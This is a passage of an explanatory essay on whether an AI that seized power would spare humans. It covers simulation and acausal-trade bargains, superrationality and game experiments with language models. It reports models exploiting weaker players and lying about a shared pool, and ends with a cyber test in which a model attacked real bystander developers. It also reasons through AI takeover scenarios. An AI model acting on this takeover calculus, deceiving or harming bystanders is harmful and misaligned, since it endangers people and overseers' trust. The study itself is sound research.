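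An AI that seized power in the real world couldn't tell which world it was in. By sparing Earth, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it wasn't. If *s* is the probability that it is in such a simulation, it does better by sparing Earth when

10*s* > 1 − *s*

so *s* has to be above one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

The change to its code would make the cooperation last. As the AI spread through space, it would become more confident that its world was real, because few simulators would bother with so much detail, but by then it would already have bound itself to cooperate. It would also have to bind its successors. This is much like the alignment problem that its makers had failed to solve, and Matolcsi would let the AI take as long as it needed to solve it.

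He would offer less if the AI killed people during the takeover, and only two planets if it kept just some of humanity alive or ran everyone as uploads. Under the full deal, people would survive and run their own affairs on Earth, but the AI would stop them from wiping themselves out. They would have no say over the rest of the universe.

He also avoids threats. Soares had argued that a capable AI would ignore them, because an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them. In this scheme, even an AI that fails the test should end up glad that it exists.

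### Who would pay?

Matolcsi admits that, despite his title, there is no trick, because humans in worlds where alignment succeeds would give up resources on behalf of humans in worlds where it fails. Writers on decision theory call this kind of bargain between parties who can't affect each other "acausal trade".

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible across all these worlds. Humans succeed in a fraction *w* of them, and in each of those they pay merciful AIs a share *P* of the resources. An AI that follows a policy of mercy gives up *c* in every other world, so the policy gains it more paperclips when

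*wP* > (1 − *w*)*c*

The table takes *c* as a billionth.

| Worlds in which humans succeed | Share of those worlds' resources they would have to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 part in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 9 parts in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in a billion | Practically everything |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | Far more than they have |

The number of simulations doesn't appear in the formula, so this AI values a million simulations that reward it with ten planets each the same as one that rewards it with ten million. Matolcsi would still run many simulations, in case the AI reasons more simply and considers only how likely it is to be in one.

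Soares doubts that *w* is large enough. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and humans may succeed in some of them. But someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance should not assume that it succeeds in 20 percent of branches, because the outcome may already be almost fixed without anyone knowing what it is. If a doomed humanity was 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, it would succeed in only about one branch in 4 × 10²², and the survivors couldn't get the others a single star by trading everything they owned. Soares chose 75 because at about that point the survivors have too little to offer for a rescue. He loosely guessed that humanity, if doomed, is further from success than that.

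Matolcsi found this hard to believe, because so much can change within a few years. A war over Taiwan, for instance, could halt chip development. He also saw no reason to count only recent branches. Worlds that split from ours 200 years ago could help too, if people there had similar worries and made similar plans. Soares replied that the earlier the split, the less the rescuers would care about us in particular, and the more lost populations they would have to save.

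Soares had also argued that most of the resources rescuers gave to AIs would be wasted on simulated AIs unlike any that had ever existed. He withdrew this argument after a private discussion with Matolcsi, because rescuers could instead look for real alien species about to build a dangerous AI and make their offer to that AI. But he still thought the scheme amounted to aliens buying us, often on a whim, and he expected the results to be weird rather than nice.

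Species that evolved might form an insurance pool, with those that survived AI rescuing those that didn't. One participant in the discussion guessed that such species control about half of all resources, and thought the pool could probably still prevent the worst slaughter if they controlled only a thousandth. In that case, by the formula above, they would have to give up about a millionth of what they had. Soares expected the required contributions to be large, because many species would fail for the same reasons.

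Another participant pointed out that this kind of trade doesn't give humans more of the multiverse. It lets them move resources from worlds where they succeed to worlds where they fail, so it works only if they succeed in some worlds.

### Would the rescuers keep their promise?

Rescuers with enough planets to make the trade might prefer to use them for something else. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two half its size, in which case the rescuers would lose by the trade. Matolcsi concedes that anyone who only wants as much happy life as possible should refuse, since the deal gives up ten planets to save one. He still wants the deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He worries that he would feel this less strongly after a million safe years, so he promised in advance to make the trade.

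The commitment problem arises again here, because humans would have to keep their promise after they had grown strong. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend his adult fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep the vow if it cost only one part in 100 million of the fortune. The commenter replied that rich people today soon run out of good uses for money, but people who wanted to create as much value as possible would have a use for every planet.

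The AI doesn't need to be sure that the rescuers will keep their promise. If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, they have to offer twice as much, which is still very little when *w* is 10 percent. But they can't offer that much when *w* is one in a billion.

An unfriendly AI could try to cancel the offer by running its own simulations after wiping out humanity. Ruthless AIs would prosper in them, so its younger self would expect to gain by being ruthless. Matolcsi replies that the AI would also have to reward the simulated AIs, which would take much more of its resources than running the simulations. Some humans would give up ten planets to save Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up more than one to gain one.

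### What would the judges want?

Soares sees no particular reason for simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals efficiently, or for making something they happened to like. Matolcsi thinks an AI would ask who would bother to simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and he considers Earth's descendants the obvious candidates. Some of these might be unfriendly AIs, but he thinks human civilizations have at least as much reason to run such simulations. He published his proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence that some people intend to reward kindness to humans.

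That is a reasonable argument that *q* is larger than *r* if the stronger agents are simulators. The argument is weaker if they are aliens, who might have no interest in Earth's history.

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), a LessWrong post, responds to the objection that the strongest agent has nobody to fear. Simulators could create rulers who believed they were all-powerful, and edit their thoughts so that even mathematics and logic seemed to confirm it. In one example, a group of old ladies rules a fantasy world by magic, and whenever they reason from first principles, they conclude that magic must exist. If they treat the weak kindly, the simulators give them resources in the real world. So even an AI that had searched its whole universe for rivals could not rule out that simulators were judging it. The hope is that this remote possibility would persuade it to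 set aside one billionth of the universe for humans.

Matolcsi objected that an AI in such deep doubt would have no idea what its judges wanted. They might be crystal people who cared only about rocks, or they might want the AI to look after octopuses. The post's author replied that the AI could be kind to all weaker agents, because there are about 10²² stars to share among them. Matolcsi pointed out that there would not be enough stars if almost anything counted as an agent, or if the AI also had to look after agents that don't exist yet.

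An AI that left Earth alone could please judges who favored humans, octopuses or Earth's rocks, all with the same sacrifice. It would not please a judge who wanted Earth's matter turned into as many new minds as possible.

### Distant agents who think alike

The third version of the argument requires neither a meeting nor a simulation. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to cooperate or defect, and they have to choose without talking to one another. Cooperating earns each of the other players $2, and defecting earns the player $5. Each player therefore gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. But everyone gets $38 if they all cooperate and only $5 if they all defect.

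Now suppose the letter tells the players that they all think about such problems in similar ways. Your own decision to cooperate is then evidence that the others will too. If it makes each of the other 19 more likely to cooperate by *d*, you can expect 38*d* more dollars from them, so cooperating is better when

38*d* > 5

or when *d* is above about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this way of reasoning superrationality.

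Oesterheld applies it to a universe, or set of universes, large enough to contain many agents who reason alike but want different things. In his example, an agent that cares only about suffering has already removed most of it nearby. It can gain 1 unit of value by removing a little more, or provide 100 units to distant agents who value things like art and science. Helping them gives it evidence that such agents are reducing suffering where they live. It should help even agents that can't help it, because it may also reason like others that can.

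Christiano argued in reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* that this kind of reasoning could lead an AI to care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilization. Soares said it had always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him. If Christiano is right, an AI that wants paperclips would spare humans to please distant agents who want species like ours to survive, hoping that those agents are making paperclips for it. But an AI that cared only about paperclips in its own galaxy would gain nothing from this. The AI also has to know roughly what the distant agents want, and Oesterheld argues that it benefits only from helping agents who also reason superrationally.

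Some people hope that an AI with this outlook would cooperate directly with the humans who made it. Soares argues that it would do so only if their choice to cooperate depended on its choice. The AI gains by defecting against a player who cooperates regardless, just as it would against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it. Humans who release an AI because they are in a hurry, or because it seems decent, would also release a treacherous one, so the AI has nothing to gain by repaying them. Soares thinks people who could tell in advance whether an AI was treacherous could probably build a friendly one and wouldn't need the bargain.

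Oesterheld doesn't rely on this more direct hope either. He thinks superrationality makes little difference to how agents on Earth should deal with one another, because they usually have better evidence of what the others will do.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", which could include advanced civilizations elsewhere. He argues that we may have moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that follows those norms. He does not promise that the norms would favor us, and he warns that it may be unwise to care only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth.

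*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical reply, asks whether anyone could test the idea. It objects that Bostrom relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens are rational and expand, and whether such different minds would reason in similar ways. Superrationality depends heavily on the last assumption. If an AI's thinking has little in common with that of distant agents, its decision to show mercy is no evidence that they would do the same.

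### Would an AI act on a remote possibility?

An AI might understand these arguments and still ignore them. Many people won't act on a one-in-a-billion chance, and they have a good reason. If they took every such chance seriously, anyone could manipulate them by promising a large enough reward. An AI that treated probabilities below one in a million as zero would take this precaution only if it thought the threat was much more likely than the simple condition requires.

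Matolcsi doubts that an AI that dismissed the idea of simulations could carry out a complicated takeover. But he admits that some people are very shrewd in politics and would never give up anything real for the sake of simulators they had never seen, and an AI could be like them.

The insurance is also weakest during the takeover. A simulated AI would lose some of its ten planets if it killed people, but in the real world even a slightly higher chance of victory would be worth far more than those planets. Matolcsi therefore thinks an AI persuaded by his argument might still use weapons of mass destruction if they were the surest way to win. He thinks it would have no reason to go on to kill people whose deaths didn't help it.

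## How do present AI systems treat weaker parties?

Researchers can't observe how a superintelligence would treat humans, but they can give current language models power over other players in games and observe how the models use it. The games are small, and the weaker players are usually copies of a model rather than people, but the results still help show why a model behaves well. It may hold back from exploiting a weaker player because it expects to earn more that way, or because it gives some weight to that player's interests. Researchers can distinguish these reasons when the weaker player has no way left to respond.

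### Kings and peasants

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each player takes between $0 and $30 a round. Whatever they leave then doubles, up to $120, so the group can take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. A player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

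In three versions of the game, one player moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as its workers, while a "king" can take everything the peasants leave. In the third version, the king also tells the peasants how large the pool is, and can lie about it. Eleven models played each version five times.

| Version | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Share of the remaining pool that the leader took per round, on average |
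|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 52 of 55 | No leader |
| Boss | 36 of 55 | 32% |
| King | 15 of 55 | 57% |
| King who can lie | 7 of 55 | 70% |

The limit on the boss made a large difference to some models. The pool always lasted 12 rounds with GPT-5 as boss, but fewer than four on average with GPT-5 as king. As king, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash took only 15 percent of what was left and always kept the pool going, but when it was allowed to lie, its pool collapsed every time. Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 took everything in the first round as kings.

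Most of these kings hurt themselves too. If each peasant takes $12, a king who takes the other $84 earns $28 and then nothing. Taking $24 a round instead would earn the king $23 in each of the first 11 rounds and still let it take everything in the last, for a total of $281. The models could work this out, since the six that Borah tested preferred the patient plan at least 92 percent of the time in a separate quiz. But one of them, GPT-4o-mini, took 96 percent of the remaining pool as king and ended every game in the first round. A superintelligence would presumably not make that mistake, so the collapses are weak evidence about how it would behave.

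The last round is more informative. As king, GPT-4o kept the pool going in all five runs by taking around $15 a round, then took about $75 in round 12. Every extra $3 it took gave it $1 but lowered each player's share of the pool, including its own, by 75 cents. Taking an extra $60 thus earned it $5 and cost each of the three peasants $15. Sparing them would have cost it only about 2 percent of its earnings from the whole game. GPT-4o wrote that it no longer had to consider regeneration and that its goal was to maximize its payoff, although the prompt hadn't given it that goal. Its earlier restraint was strategic, and it took more once holding back no longer earned it more money.

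Borah also had two people label 360 of the models' explanations as considerate or self-interested, and concluded that models reason more selfishly when they are dominant. The table gives the percentage of considerate explanations for three models.

| Role | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker under a boss | 88 | 68 | 90 |
| Boss | 78 | 83 | 80 |
| Peasant under a king | 87 | 62 | 35 |
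| King | 90 | 78 | 25 |
| Peasant under a king who can lie | 88 | 50 | 31 |
| King who can lie | 50 | 14 | 0 |

The pattern is clear only when the king can lie. In the other versions, o3 was more considerate as the leader than as a subordinate. GPT-5 became selfish in both roles once there was a king, and when playing a peasant it argued that there was no point in holding back. There were only ten explanations for each model, role and version, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

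When kings could lie, they misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it. This is closer to bluffing than to betrayal, because the rules allowed lying and the peasants knew this. Borah also tried calling the players "Agent A" and "Agent D" to check whether the models were just acting out stories about kings. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly as before.

In the human experiment that inspired these games, 19 kings took an average of $18.16. In the first round, GPT-4o took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. The people played only once, so they had no later rounds to protect, while the models had eleven more rounds to play.

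### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that reasoning models can be less cooperative than other models. In one, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a common-pot game like the one Hauser and colleagues ran with people. Each copy had 20 tokens per round. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed five tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time, and o1-preview did so 51 percent of the time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 never did. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, never did either at its medium reasoning setting.

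Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from four developers, with and without extended reasoning, on games that included the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. They ran 100 trials of each game.

| Without and with extended reasoning | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Gives away in the dictator game |
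|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, then 16% | 50%, then 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96%, then 3% | 47%, then 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3%, then 0% | 49%, then 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its extended thinking | 100%, then 96% | 41%, then 32% |

Reasoning reduced generosity in every pair, but by much less in the dictator game than the first two rows of the prisoner's dilemma would suggest. The recipient in a dictator game is like humans who have nothing to offer and no way to retaliate. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it gave the recipient in the dictator game 28 percent of its money. A model may defect in the prisoner's dilemma because it expects the other player to defect, so its choice there is weak evidence of how it treats the powerless. The dictator game is better evidence of a model's values, although points that can't buy anything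 are easy to give away.

Newer models do not always cooperate less than older ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, cooperated in 54 percent of rounds, and the older GPT-4o in 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 3.5 both cooperated in 57 percent. On average, the newer models cooperated 91 percent of the time with a generous partner and 18 percent with an extortionate one.

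Reasoning may make models follow incentives more closely, which would help reconcile these results. It would favor defection in Li and Shirado's single-round games and cooperation over 20 rounds with a generous partner. It doesn't explain why o1-mini contributed so little over 15 rounds, even though everyone would have earned more by contributing. The older and newer models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not have caused the change in behavior.

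Training seems to have a large effect on how much a model cooperates. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found that cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than a model's size or reasoning ability did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. Over a similar period, cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 percent. The ranking is rough, because the strongest models faced only fixed programs, once per condition, while the smaller ones also played one another. Still, the opposite trends at the two companies suggest that greater capability does not steadily push models toward either cooperation or defection.

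### When the future is short

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered small commercial models in tournaments like Axelrod's and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. They told the models to maximize their total score.

| Chance that each round is the last | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
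| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In the last row, the effective discount factor is at most 0.25, well below the 0.5 needed for even permanent retaliation to deter defection, so defecting was Gemini's best choice if only points mattered. Higher-scoring players also multiplied between phases of the tournament. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while OpenAI's model died out. Their average scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move, but the reproduction rules greatly magnified small differences. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

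Gemini's behavior is a small example of what critics of Waser's argument fear. Someone who saw it only in the longer matches would have thought it was a dependable partner.

A known last round is a more direct test, because a player gains nothing by cooperating in it. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round, compared with the usual 10 to 20 percent for people. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that it may just not be inclined to reason backward from the end of the game.

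de Melo and colleagues found an even sharper split when the partner had been generous. In the 20th round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, although it could have had 7 points instead of 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if it had heard that its partner had a good reputation, which is hard to square with Gemini 3 Pro's record in Affonso's games.

Claude's choice in the last round is some evidence of a motive other than winning points, but that motive may be to return favors. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after its partner had defected. It's unclear what a superintelligence with that habit would do once humans had nothing to contribute.

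### Paying to protect someone else

A law among AIs would protect humans only if some AIs were willing to enforce it. Li and Shirado tested something similar by letting models pay to punish a player who had treated a third player unfairly. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, and o1, a reasoning model, did so in 59. Reasoning also reduced punishment by Gemini, from all 100 trials to 81, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning model.

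Models punished much less in the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, where players could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. People in the original human experiment punished about five times for every three rewards. DeepSeek-V3 punished once for every 20 rewards, and GPT-4o never punished, although it had nearly always done so in Li and Shirado's game. Rewards alone kept up contributions among copies of GPT-4o, but they might not deter an AI that gained more by robbing humans than other AIs would pay it not to.

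### Who gains when a stronger model bargains?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices.

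People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

These gaps reflect skill, since both models were trying to get good deals for the people they represented. They fit Mohseni's point that trade can leave both sides better off while the stronger bargainer takes most of the gain. Humans bargaining with a superintelligence would face a much wider gap in skill, and might be just as satisfied with the result. But everyone in this market could turn down an offer and keep their belongings.

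### How much depends on the setup

The same model can look kind in one experiment and selfish in another, so a single cooperation rate doesn't establish its general disposition. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, however much of the game's history it was shown. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 22 percent after its partner had defected. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time in *The Memory Curse* when shown one past round, but only 25 percent when shown 80.

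The models were also trained on writing about these games. Claude and GPT-5.2 both mentioned tit for tat when explaining their moves to de Melo and colleagues. A model that has learned from human writing that decent players return favors may do so without having worked out that this benefits it, and without caring about its partner. That habit could be useful, and it would support the view that training will leave AIs with some concern for people. None of these experiments shows whether the habit would survive in an agent that could rethink its own goals and stood to gain something much more valuable than points.

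### People outside the game

Some of the most worrying evidence comes from tests that were not about cooperation. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 targeted real software developers who had nothing to do with the test. It could have left them alone and lost only one possible way of completing its task. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

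Researchers often worry that models may behave better when they suspect a test, and so look safer than they are. In a UK cyber test, Mythos 5's suspicion may have made its behavior worse. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model had reasoned that the outside website was probably real, but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Anthropic investigated other cybersecurity tests and found the same tendency to dismiss evidence that a target was real, along with a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. That looks more like carelessness about bystanders than hostility toward them. An agent that kept this trait as it became more powerful could do people great harm even when it would lose almost nothing by sparing them.
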